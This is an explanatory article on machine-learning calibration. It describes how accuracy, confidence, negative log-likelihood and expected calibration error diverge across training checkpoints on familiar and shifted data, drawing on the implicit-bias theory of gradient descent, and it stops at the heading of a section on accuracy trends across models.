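# How confidence and accuracy change across training checkpoints, on familiar and on shifted data

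## What is measured at a training checkpoint

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output, in many small steps. At each step, an algorithm takes a batch of examples, measures how badly the network predicts their answers, and changes the parameters slightly to improve those predictions. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for 10,000 steps with 128 images per batch. The training set has 50,000 images, so this is about 26 epochs. Developers of language models more often measure training in steps or tokens, the word fragments these models read and write.

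A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved at one step of training. Developers keep checkpoints partly so that they can resume training after a crash, but a series of them also records how the model learned. A researcher can load each copy, test it on the same questions and plot the scores against training time. Accuracy, confidence and loss often change differently. For example, a model may keep getting more answers right while its test loss gets worse. The results also depend on whether the test data are in-distribution (ID), meaning drawn from the same distribution as the training data. ID test data are typically a random portion that the developers held back. Gains on ID data may shrink, vanish or reverse on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from a different distribution.

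The spacing of checkpoints limits which changes researchers can detect. *Pythia* (2023) describes a suite of language models built for this kind of research. Every model was trained on the data in the same order, and researchers can link each checkpoint to the exact text used up to that point. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, count 154 public checkpoints per Pythia model: one before training, ten at doubling intervals from step 1 to step 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. SmolLM3, another open model, has one only every 40,000 steps, so a rise and fall within its first few thousand steps would not show up.

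### Logits, probabilities and loss

For a question with $K$ possible answers, a classifier's last layer outputs $K$ numbers called logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The model's answer is the option with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two options, a gap of 0.85 gives a confidence of 0.70, and a gap of 4.6 gives 0.99.

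In a language model, the options are all the tokens in the vocabulary, about 50,000 of them in Pythia. The network computes a vector called the hidden state from the text so far. Each token's logit is the dot product of the hidden state and that token's row in a matrix called the readout. Training changes both the hidden state and the readout. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a Pythia model at step 1,000 processed the words "The keys to the cabinet". With the readout from that checkpoint, the incorrect "is" had a higher logit than "are". With the readout from the end of training, the same hidden state produced a higher logit for "are". A wrong answer early in training is therefore weak evidence that the network has not yet picked up the relevant information.

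Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's answer is correct. It depends only on the sign of the margin, the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the others. The negative log-likelihood (NLL), also called cross-entropy loss, depends on the margin's size as well. For $n$ questions, with $p_i(y_i)$ the probability that the model gave to the correct answer of question $i$,

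$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i(y_i)$$

In the negative log-likelihood (NLL), a correct answer to which the model gave probability 0.99 adds 0.01 to the sum, and one to which it gave probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The amount a single answer can add has no upper limit. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) writes the NLL as a sum instead of an average. Either way, its expected value is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

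Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. Of all the predictions that a perfectly calibrated model makes with confidence 0.8, 80% are right. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $\hat{P}$ its confidence and $Y$ the truth,

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

A finite test set cannot settle this for every value of $p$, so researchers sort the predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

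$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and acc and conf are its accuracy and mean confidence.

A model can have a low ECE and still be poor. On two-way questions with balanced answers, a model that guesses at random with confidence 0.50 has an ECE of about zero. Overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can also cancel out, which lowers ECE. ECE also depends on which examples are used to measure it. Morosini and colleagues found that training with the optimizer Muon (an optimizer is the rule that turns errors into parameter changes) brought ECE on the training images to nearly zero, while ECE on test images stayed high.

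### Ten questions, two checkpoints

Suppose that a model answers ten two-way questions at two points in training. Checkpoint A gets seven right and has confidence 0.70 on every question. Checkpoint B, from later in the run, gets eight right and has confidence 0.99 on every question. All of a checkpoint's predictions fall into one bin, so its ECE is simply the distance between its accuracy and its confidence. For the NLL,

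$$\text{A: } -(0.7 \ln 0.70 + 0.3 \ln 0.30) = 0.61 \qquad \text{B: } -(0.8 \ln 0.99 + 0.2 \ln 0.01) = 0.93$$

Now put ten questions from a shifted source to the same two checkpoints, and let each get five right with its confidence unchanged.

| | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data, A | 70% | 0.61 | 0 |
| Familiar data, B | 80% | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Shifted data, A | 50% | 0.78 | 0.20 |
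| Shifted data, B | 50% | 2.31 | 0.49 |

On the familiar questions, B is more accurate than A but has worse NLL and ECE. Two wrong answers at 0.99 confidence account for 0.92 of its 0.93 NLL. If B had given the same ten answers at confidence 0.80, its NLL would have been 0.50, lower than A's. Its confidence could have been as high as about 0.94 before its NLL exceeded A's. The NLL of 0.50 is B's refinement error, the loss that remains after confidence is optimally corrected. On the shifted questions, accuracy stays the same while NLL triples, so tracking accuracy alone would miss the change.

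Test error and test NLL can also move in opposite directions in real training runs. In 2017, Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. During part of training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test NLL got worse. They link this to a network's ability to keep lowering its training loss by raising its confidence, even when it already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly.

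A language model's loss on the right answer can rise while its accuracy holds steady, even if the model has not become surer of its choice. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports on a one-billion-parameter model trained on the same 1.5 billion tokens 64 times. As the model overfitted, the NLL of both the correct and the wrong options on multiple-choice tests rose. A language model divides probability among all the texts it could produce, so the listed options can all become less probable together, while accuracy depends only on which of them is most probable.

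### Kinds of unfamiliar data

Out-of-distribution test data can differ from the training data in several ways. The mildest difference is new images of the same classes, which can introduce an unintended shift even when they are carefully collected to match the original distribution. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling error was about one point, too small to explain the drop. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that part of the drop came from a statistical bias in how the replication matched image quality.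 After correcting for this bias, they estimated that only 3.6 of 11.7 points remained unexplained.

The classes also stay the same under larger changes of source. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or regions. Each domain $d$ has its own distribution $P_d$, and the training distribution is $\sum_d q_d P_d$ with weights $q_d$. *WILDS* calls the problem domain generalization if the test domains are absent from training, as when tissue slides come from a new hospital, and subpopulation shift if the test domains all appeared in training but with different weights.

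Changing only the proportions of groups in a test set can change a model's score substantially. In one example from Koh and colleagues, a classifier of land use in satellite images reached 55.3% accuracy on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa. The same model would score 53% on a test set with nine American images for every African one, and 35% with the ratio reversed. *Change is Hard* (2023) distinguishes such imbalances from spurious correlations, in which an attribute is correlated with a label in the training data but not in the test data, and raises the model's confidence in that label.

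Test data can also change the rules, so that a familiar-looking question has a new right answer. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models on a card game where the player combines four cards into a formula that equals 24. Jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test. For the hand 5, 4, 7 and king, (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 works under the training rule, but the test rule requires a different formula, such as (13 − 5) × (7 − 4). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the standard term for such cases, concept shift, in which the inputs keep their distribution $p(x)$ while the labelling $p(y \mid x)$ changes. The card game fits that definition only loosely, because the prompt states the rule in force, so the input changes too.

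A model can therefore fail the test by ignoring the new rule or by being bad at the arithmetic. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) separates these failures by checking whether a response gives the face cards their new values and forms a legal formula, whether or not the formula reaches the target.

New task domains are even further from the training data. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on mathematics problems and used code, logic puzzles, tables and commonsense questions as OOD tests. These tests may share little with the training data beyond the language and a general need for reasoning, so "distribution shift" is a rather loose term for the difference.

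Finally, an input may belong to none of the classifier's classes. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. It ought to make no prediction, but softmax still assigns all the probability to foods. Accuracy, NLL and ECE, as defined above, need a correct answer among the options, so they don't apply here. Researchers instead test OOD detection, which is whether a score such as confidence distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that there is no particular reason to expect a classifier to pass this test, since a network that separates cats from dogs may confidently misclassify an airplane that has the features it uses to tell them apart.

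A result for one kind of shift is weak evidence about the others because each causes a different kind of failure. Better recognition of blurry photographs does not help a model that ignores a new card rule, and neither skill lets a food classifier decline to answer. Results can differ even between shifts that sound alike. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compares image classifiers by effective robustness, their OOD accuracy beyond what ID accuracy predicts. Across eight comparisons of artificial shifts (added corruptions or adversarial attacks) with natural changes of dataset, the correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.61, and most were weak.

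*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result within a single language task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. After fine-tuning on the SNLI dataset, the 30-billion-parameter OPT model scored 86.0% on MNLI, a related dataset, and 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%.

### Three meanings of "diverge"

The claim that ID and OOD performance diverge during training can mean different things. Suppose ID accuracy rises from 80% to 90% between two checkpoints, and OOD accuracy starts at 60%, so the gap is 20 points at first. The gap grows to 25 points if OOD accuracy rises to 65%, to 30 if it stays at 60%, and to 35 if it drops to 55%. A wider gap alone therefore doesn't show whether OOD accuracy improved, levelled off or got worse. The later checkpoint is better on both kinds of data if OOD accuracy rises to 65%, but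 it is a bad choice for anyone who expects shifted data if OOD accuracy drops to 55%.

When ID accuracy rises, the gap between ID and OOD accuracy changes by $(1 - b)\,\Delta\text{ID}$, where the slope $b = \Delta\text{OOD} / \Delta\text{ID}$. If $b$ is between 0 and 1, both accuracies improve but the gap widens. The gap also widens if $b$ is zero, when OOD accuracy stays flat, or negative, when OOD accuracy falls. If $b$ is above 1, the gap narrows.

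Accuracy on shifted data can actually fall during training. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, followed models through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training to imitate given answers. On the card game with changed face-card values, accuracy peaked early and then fell. Meanwhile, accuracy on familiar data kept rising and test loss kept falling, so neither measurement revealed the decline.

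Any claim of divergence also needs a stated metric and the accuracy expected from guessing. In the ten-question example, OOD accuracy levels off while OOD loss climbs steeply. On two-way questions, accuracy that stays at 50% means only that the model was guessing throughout, which is a different finding from accuracy that stays at 80%.

### One run or many models

Recht and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on the rebuilt test set against its accuracy on the original, and the points fell close to a straight line. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, so the models that did better on the old images lost less accuracy on the new ones. But each point was a different, fully trained model, and the models spanned a decade of architectures, so the plot does not show that any one network's gap between the two accuracies shrank as it trained.

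Comparing checkpoints of one run holds the architecture, starting parameters and training data source fixed, so differences in these can't explain differences in scores. Boglioni and colleagues found that the largest OPT model beat the other models on most of their OOD test sets. This doesn't establish that success on one set carries over to another, because large models tend to be better at everything. They therefore predicted the OOD score from the ID score at each checkpoint within a run, and tested whether the prediction errors on two OOD sets rose and fell together. The errors on a given pair of sets moved together for some models and in opposite directions for others, with no trend by model size. Their runs were small (at most 128 training examples, three repetitions) and covered one task, so the result is a reason to be cautious about generalizing from one OOD set to another, but it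 doesn't establish a general rule.

Within-run curves have a weakness too, because developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of the parameter changes) towards the end of a run, and checkpoints from the middle are saved before this happens. Qi and colleagues trained one model on 40 billion tokens with a complete schedule and compared it with the 40-billion-token checkpoint of a 160-billion-token run. After identical brief fine-tuning, the finished model solved 18.0% of easy competition mathematics problems in at least one of 16 attempts, while the intermediate checkpoint solved 9.4%. On simpler language tests, the two differed by only 0.3 points. The schedule can also cause sudden changes in a curve. In the CIFAR-100 run of Guo and colleagues, error and NLL both dropped immediately when the learning rate fell tenfold at epoch 250.

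Some published curves look like the history of one run but combine results from several. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model six separate times, for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 epochs, each time with a full learning-rate schedule. They report that OOD performance peaked at two to four epochs of fine-tuning, while ID performance rose until about eight. A developer can use this result to decide how long to fine-tune, but would need checkpoints from the 32-epoch run to learn whether that model's OOD performance passed through a peak at its third epoch.

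## Why confidence keeps rising after accuracy levels off

Once a classifier gets every training example right, the simplest way to keep lowering its training loss is to enlarge its logits. Doubling them all leaves every answer unchanged but makes each correct answer more probable. On test data, where some answers are wrong, the same doubling also raises the model's confidence in its wrong answers. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked out how fast the logits grow in the simplest kind of classifier.

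### A loss with no lowest point

Their classifier is linear and has two classes. It has a weight vector $w$, and its answer depends on the sign of the score $w \cdot x$ for an input $x$. To simplify the notation, flip the sign of every input from the second class, so that a positive score is always correct. The score is then the margin, and the loss on one example is

$$\ell(w \cdot x) = \ln\left(1 + e^{-w \cdot x}\right)$$

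This is the NLL for two options. Gradient descent changes the weights at each step in the direction that lowers the total training loss fastest. With learning rate $\eta$,

$$w(t+1) = w(t) + \eta \sum_n \frac{x_n}{1 + e^{\,w(t) \cdot x_n}}$$

Each example pulls the weights towards itself, and the pull weakens as its margin grows.

The theorem assumes that the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some vector $w_*$ gives every training example a positive score. Scaling up $w_*$ brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite vector makes it exactly zero. Gradient descent never stops changing the weights, because the component of each update along $w_*$ is a sum of positive terms. With a small enough learning rate, the loss tends to zero, which can only happen if the weights grow without limit.

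The direction of the weights does settle. When margins are large, an example with margin $m$ pulls with a strength of about $e^{-m}$, so one with margin 5 pulls about 150 times as hard as one with margin 10. As the weights grow, nearly all of the pull comes from the training examples closest to the decision boundary, called support vectors. The weights therefore approach a positive combination of support vectors, and this property identifies the maximum-margin separator:

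$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{such that } w \cdot x_n \ge 1 \text{ for every } n$$

The classifier's boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This results from how gradient descent approaches a minimum at infinity, not from an explicit term in the loss.

The speed comes from a similar argument. Suppose that the weights are $\hat{w}$ times some growing number $g(t)$. The support vectors then have margin $g(t)$ and pull with strength $e^{-g(t)}$. If $g(t) = \log t$, the pull is $1/t$, which is also the rate at which $\log t$ grows, so the two sides match. The full result is

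$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t)$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset and otherwise grows no faster than $\log \log t$. The starting weights don't affect the limiting direction.

After $t$ training steps, the training loss falls like $1/t$, while the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example approaches its maximum only at rate $1/\log t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the gap between that distance and its maximum. The boundary can therefore keep moving, and test accuracy can keep improving, long after the training loss is tiny.

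### What happens to the wrong answers

This example ignores the remainder. A support vector has $\hat{w} \cdot x = 1$, so its margin at step $t$ is $\log t$ and its loss is $\ln(1 + 1/t)$, or about $1/t$. A validation point with $\hat{w} \cdot x = -0.5$ is on the wrong side of the boundary, half as far from it as the support vectors, and its loss is $\ln(1 + \sqrt{t})$. From $t = 100$ to $t = 10{,}000$, this loss rises from 2.40 to 4.62, and the confidence in the wrong answer rises from 0.91 to 0.99.

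The loss on a validation point equally far on the correct side falls only from 0.095 to 0.010, so the increase from one wrong point outweighs the decrease from about 26 right ones. If a validation set consists of these two kinds of points, its average loss rises over this period when more than 3.7% of them are wrong. If training continues for long enough, a single error is enough to make the average loss rise. Soudry and colleagues prove that the validation loss grows at least as fast as $\log t$ if the maximum-margin separator gets even one validation point wrong.

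The same calculation shows what a shift in the data does. For large $t$, a wrong point with $\hat{w} \cdot x = -d$ has a loss of about $d \log t$, and the loss on correct points tends to zero. If a share $q$ of the test set is wrong, with average depth $\bar{d}$, then

$$\text{NLL} \approx q\,\bar{d}\,\log t$$

A shifted test set usually has a larger $q$, so its loss climbs faster even if accuracy doesn't change at all. The loss also climbs faster if the shift pushes the errors deeper into the wrong side. Suppose that every test point lies at depth 0.5, with 10% of the familiar points and 30% of the shifted ones on the wrong side:

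| | $t = 100$ | $t = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, both sets | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| NLL, familiar (90% accuracy) | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| NLL, shifted (70% accuracy) | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| ECE, familiar | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| ECE, shifted | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The difference in NLL between the two sets doubles, from 0.46 to 0.92, while the difference in ECE stays at 0.20. As confidence approaches 1 everywhere, ECE in this example can rise only to the error rate, which is 0.10 on one set and 0.30 on the other, but NLL has no upper limit. Only the scale of the logits changes between the two columns, so temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, could undo the change.

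### The pattern in deep networks

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs with a constant learning rate and no regularization (nothing added to keep the weights small).

| Epoch | 50 | 200 | 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the last layer's weights | 13.6 | 19.6 | 20.3 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.6% | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
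| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 11.1% | 9.1% | 8.9% | 8.9% |

Validation loss more than doubled while validation error fell by 3.5 points. Most of the drop in error came before epoch 400, when the network still got a few training images wrong and the theorem's conditions did not yet hold. After that, the error fell by only 0.2 points, too little to show that the last 3,600 epochs helped. The weights and the loss grew over the same period, which fits the theory better.

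In the same year, Guo and colleagues reported the CIFAR-100 run in which test error fell while test NLL got worse. They had no theorem to explain it, but they varied the network and the training to see which factors were associated with poor calibration. ECE grew substantially as they made networks deeper or wider. It shrank as they strengthened weight decay, a regularizer that pulls all weights towards zero, and it kept shrinking well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. They did not claim that any of these factors caused the miscalibration, but the weight decay result is what we would expect if growing weights caused it, since weight decay directly opposes that growth.

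### Which examples carry the rising loss

Average loss could also rise because many correct answers are moving closer to the decision boundary, but this effect is limited. When a model chooses correctly among $K$ options, its probability for that option is at least $1/K$, so the loss on a correct answer cannot exceed $\ln K$, or about 2.3 with ten classes, while the loss on a wrong answer has no upper limit.

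Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, measured test NLL separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images. They trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold after epoch 150. From then on the average test NLL rose, entirely because of the misclassified images, while NLL on the correctly classified ones kept falling. The predicted distributions became more concentrated for both groups, so the network's confidence rose on its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

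The examples in each group change from one checkpoint to the next, which complicates the comparison. If a network corrects the mistakes with the lowest loss, the average loss of the remaining mistakes rises even if the loss on each one stays the same. This could explain part of the rise in loss within the misclassified group, but not the rise over the whole test set, because correcting a mistake lowers the total loss.

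In *Pre-interpolation Loss Behaviour in Neural Networks*, Venter, Theunissen and Davel (2021) tracked the loss on individual validation images. They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and FMNIST (pictures of clothing), with as little regularization as possible. At each epoch, they marked an image as an outlier if its loss was more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile. The images with extreme losses at the end had been outliers for most of training, and a large majority of images were never outliers. The average validation loss therefore rose because of a small and fairly constant set of images, while the loss on most others fell. Some weights grew markedly at the same points in training as these extreme losses.

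Whether accuracy fell as loss rose also depended on network size. Venter and colleagues trained 95 networks, with 7 to 2,000 units per hidden layer, on 5,000 MNIST digits until each network classified every training digit correctly. As validation loss rose from its lowest point, the smallest networks lost accuracy, which is ordinary overfitting, while the larger ones tended to gain accuracy.

*Overfitting Mechanism and Avoidance in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar separation. Across 20 models saved during training, the loss distributions of correctly and incorrectly classified validation examples hardly overlapped. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a wrong answer always has a loss of at least $\ln 2$, about 0.69, and most correct answers in a trained classifier have a lower loss than that.

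The pattern also appears outside the standard image collections. In *Learning from few examples* (2022), a network learned to classify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Validation loss rose for most of training while accuracy kept improving. By the end, the network gave only probabilities near zero or one on the training images, and its confident mistakes on validation images raised the loss more than the additional correct answers lowered it.

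Researchers give opposite advice based on such curves. Soudry and colleagues recommend watching the validation error and ignoring the rise in validation loss, since the classifier may still be improving. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) recommends stopping near the lowest validation loss. In that run, validation loss was lowest at epochs 4 to 6, and accuracy fell from 74.8% to 73.6% between epochs 6 and 9, so training longer improved neither measure. Mukhoti and colleagues did find a trade-off between calibration and accuracy. Their checkpoint with the best validation ECE had better test calibration than the one with the best accuracy, but a significantly higher test error.

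### Curvature, margins and the choice of optimizer

Morosini and colleagues followed calibration alongside curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the parameters change. Their measure was the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the loss's second derivatives. It is expensive to compute, so they used a small network with two hidden layers of 200 units and a 5,000-image training set from CIFAR-10. They compared five optimizers, each at four learning rates:

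- Gradient descent (GD) uses the whole training set at each step.
- Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch.
- AdamW adapts the step size for each parameter.
- Muon rescales each update so that all directions contribute about equally.
- Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) lowers the worst loss in a small neighbourhood of the current parameters.

On the training images, ECE and curvature both started low, rose, peaked at about the same time and then fell. On test images, the two were still correlated for three optimizers but not for the other two. The table gives the average correlation between ECE and curvature over a run.

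| | GD | SGD | AdamW | Muon | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Test images | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.98 |

Any two curves that rise and fall at roughly the same time will be strongly correlated, so these correlations alone are weak evidence of cause. Morosini and colleagues tested whether a flatter loss makes a network better calibrated. SAM kept curvature lower than ordinary training did, but its ECE on the training images peaked at about the same height. Muon and BulkSGD, which removes the steepest directions from each update, both had much lower peaks, even though BulkSGD's curvature climbed into the thousands. Flatness alone therefore does not explain the low training ECE.

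Their explanation for the link is that both quantities depend on the margins. The argument for ECE takes three steps. First, ECE is at most the average gap between an answer's confidence and its correctness, counted as 1 or 0. Second, that gap is never larger than $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct answer. This is exact for a correct answer, and for a wrong one the confidence is part of the probability that the model withheld from the correct option. Third, the softmax formula gives $1 - p_y \le (K-1)e^{-m}$ for an example with margin $m$. Averaging over examples,

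$$\text{ECE} \le (K-1)\,Q, \qquad Q = \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-m}\right]$$

The bound on curvature is the same $Q$ times a factor that measures how strongly the parameters affect the logits. If that factor does not grow too large, large margins make both quantities small.

Once the network gets every training example right, training ECE is also at least $Q/K$. In the linear example, the support vectors have margin $\log t$, so $Q$ and training ECE both shrink like $1/t$. On test data, the upper bound $(K-1)Q$ soon exceeds 1, the largest possible ECE. With 10% of the familiar test points wrong in that example, the bound is about 1.1 at $t = 100$ and 10 at $t = 10{,}000$, whereas the true ECE is 0.01 and 0.09. Wrong answers with large negative margins raise both the bound and the true ECE, but the bound is too loose to predict how badly calibrated a network will be.

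Margins may also explain why Muon left test ECE high after bringing training ECE close to zero. In the small network, Muon produced unusually large training margins. Morosini and colleagues consider these margins fragile, meaning that they are large at the training images but collapse when the input changes slightly. A test image resembles a slightly changed training image, so its margin may not be large.

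To make margins less fragile, they added two terms to cross-entropy, giving a training loss called CalMO. A robustness term penalizes changes in the network's probabilities when an adversary slightly alters the pixels. A smoothness term penalizes the squared gradient of the margin with respect to the input, to discourage steep drops in the margin near training images. They tested CalMO on a 20-layer network trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, and chose each run's checkpoint by its validation performance. These are the test ECEs for CalMO and other losses, including label smoothing and focal loss, two established alternatives. Label smoothing lowers the target probability slightly below 1, and focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently.

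| | SGD | AdamW | Muon | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.081 | 0.061 | 0.065 | 0.020 |
| Smoothness term only | 0.053 | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.016 |
| Robustness term only | 0.062 | 0.039 | 0.052 | 0.021 |
| CalMO (both terms) | 0.056 | 0.045 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| Label smoothing | 0.082 | 0.059 | 0.045 | 0.067 |
| Focal loss | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.089 |

CalMO had a lower ECE than cross-entropy with every optimizer, and average accuracy rose by 0.2 to 4.9 points. But it ranked first only with Muon, where its lead over focal loss was smaller than the variation between runs. With SGD, focal loss did clearly better. The robustness term also adds computation, since each training step includes a three-step search for the adversarial image. Plain cross-entropy did not catch up when trained longer, because those runs reached their best validation result well before step 10,000 and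 then got worse.

The results for plain cross-entropy also weaken the case that Muon is especially prone to overconfidence. In this larger network, SGD had a higher test ECE than Muon, and all four optimizers ended with a training ECE of 0.006 or less. The gap between training and test calibration therefore seems to be a general effect of fitting the training set perfectly. All these experiments used small image classifiers, and Morosini and colleagues leave language models to future work.

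### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about linear classifiers, whose logits double when the weights double. In a deep network, doubling the weights of every layer can multiply the logits by much more. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied networks in which multiplying all parameters by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. Many standard networks have this property without their bias terms (the constants added at each layer), and $L$ is then the number of layers. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, the norm of the parameters grows like $(\log t)^{1/L}$. The logits scale with the $L$-th power of this norm, so they grow like $\log t$, as in the linear case.

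The result about direction is weaker than in the linear case. The parameters approach directions that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, but other directions may have larger margins. For networks with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, the proof also requires infinitely small training steps.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and to a wider range of activation functions. The norm again grows without limit while the direction converges. The proof requires the training loss to be already very small, below a threshold that depends on how far the network departs from exact scaling. These theorems describe behaviour as training time goes to infinity, so they support the explanation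 for deep networks but do not predict when a given run's test loss will start to rise.

The optimizer affects which separator the weights approach. In a small experiment by Soudry and colleagues, adding momentum, which carries over part of the previous update, did not change the direction the weights approached, but using Adam, a close relative of AdamW, did. For a classifier with a single weight matrix, *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) contrasts gradient descent with an exact form of Muon. Gradient descent maximizes the margin relative to the square root of the sum of squared weights, while this form of Muon maximizes it relative to the most that the matrix can stretch any input. Separators that all classify the training set perfectly can still misclassify different test points.

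The loss function matters more, because the argument depends on a loss with no minimum at finite weights. Morosini and colleagues also trained networks with squared error, using a target of 1 for the correct logit and 0 for the others. A network can reach these targets, and with ten classes they correspond to a confidence of only $e/(e+9)$, or 0.23. The networks ended up badly underconfident on training images they classified correctly. Weight decay has a related effect on cross-entropy. It penalizes large weights, which gives the total loss a minimum at finite weights, so confidence stops growing at a level that depends on the strength of the penalty.

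Stopping a run early is roughly like training to the end with stronger weight decay. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) compared the weights after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ with the weights that minimize the loss under a weight decay penalty of strength $1/(\eta t)$. The two vectors never differ in direction by more than 45 degrees, and the ratio of their lengths stays between 0.585 and 3.415.

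Their main result qualifies the optimistic reading of a rising validation loss. They studied linear classifiers with more parameters than training examples and with noisy labels, so even the best possible classifier makes mistakes. A linear classifier can still separate the training data, but only because it has enough parameters to fit the noise. If gradient descent runs forever, the expected test loss grows without limit and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. If it stops at the right time, both the excess loss and the calibration error shrink towards zero as the training set grows. The theorem doesn't give a way to find that time, because finding it exactly would require knowing the true classifier.

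Continued training can also reduce accuracy. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues with 2,000 parameters and 1,000 training examples, test error and test loss were both low at a suitable stopping point, and both rose as the classifier began to fit the training set perfectly. They prove that, for one class of such problems, any classifier with no training errors needs exponentially many examples to come close to the best possible accuracy, while early stopping needs only polynomially many. Validation loss can therefore rise while the decision boundary improves, as Soudry and colleagues suggest, or while it gets worse, which is more likely when the labels are noisy.

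Finally, the theorem assumes that the model is trained on the same examples repeatedly. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) tested how much this matters by training an image classifier to tell cars from trucks in synthetic pictures modelled on CIFAR-10. In one run, the classifier made 100 passes over 10,000 images. Early in the run, its ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images, although its test error was above 20%. After about 1,000 batches, training ECE went to zero, while test ECE rose until it was close to the test error, which is also its limit in the linear example.

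The other version received fresh images throughout, and its test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05. A fresh image is like a test image because the model has had no chance to memorize it. If the model is confidently wrong about it, the error immediately produces a large correction. Carrell and colleagues found that, across several architectures and throughout training, the gap between training and test ECE was no larger than the gap between training and test error. They present this as an empirical regularity with exceptions. It fits pretrained language models, which see most of their text only once or a few times and whose confidence largely does not keep rising after accuracy levels off.

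## How accuracy on shifted data follows accuracy on familiar data during a run

On many shifted test sets, a network's accuracy follows its accuracy on familiar data so closely that researchers can predict one from the other. This holds both across very different models and across the checkpoints of a single run. Growing logits explain why a network's loss on shifted data can rise, but they don't explain why its accuracy there changes.

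### A line through thousands of models

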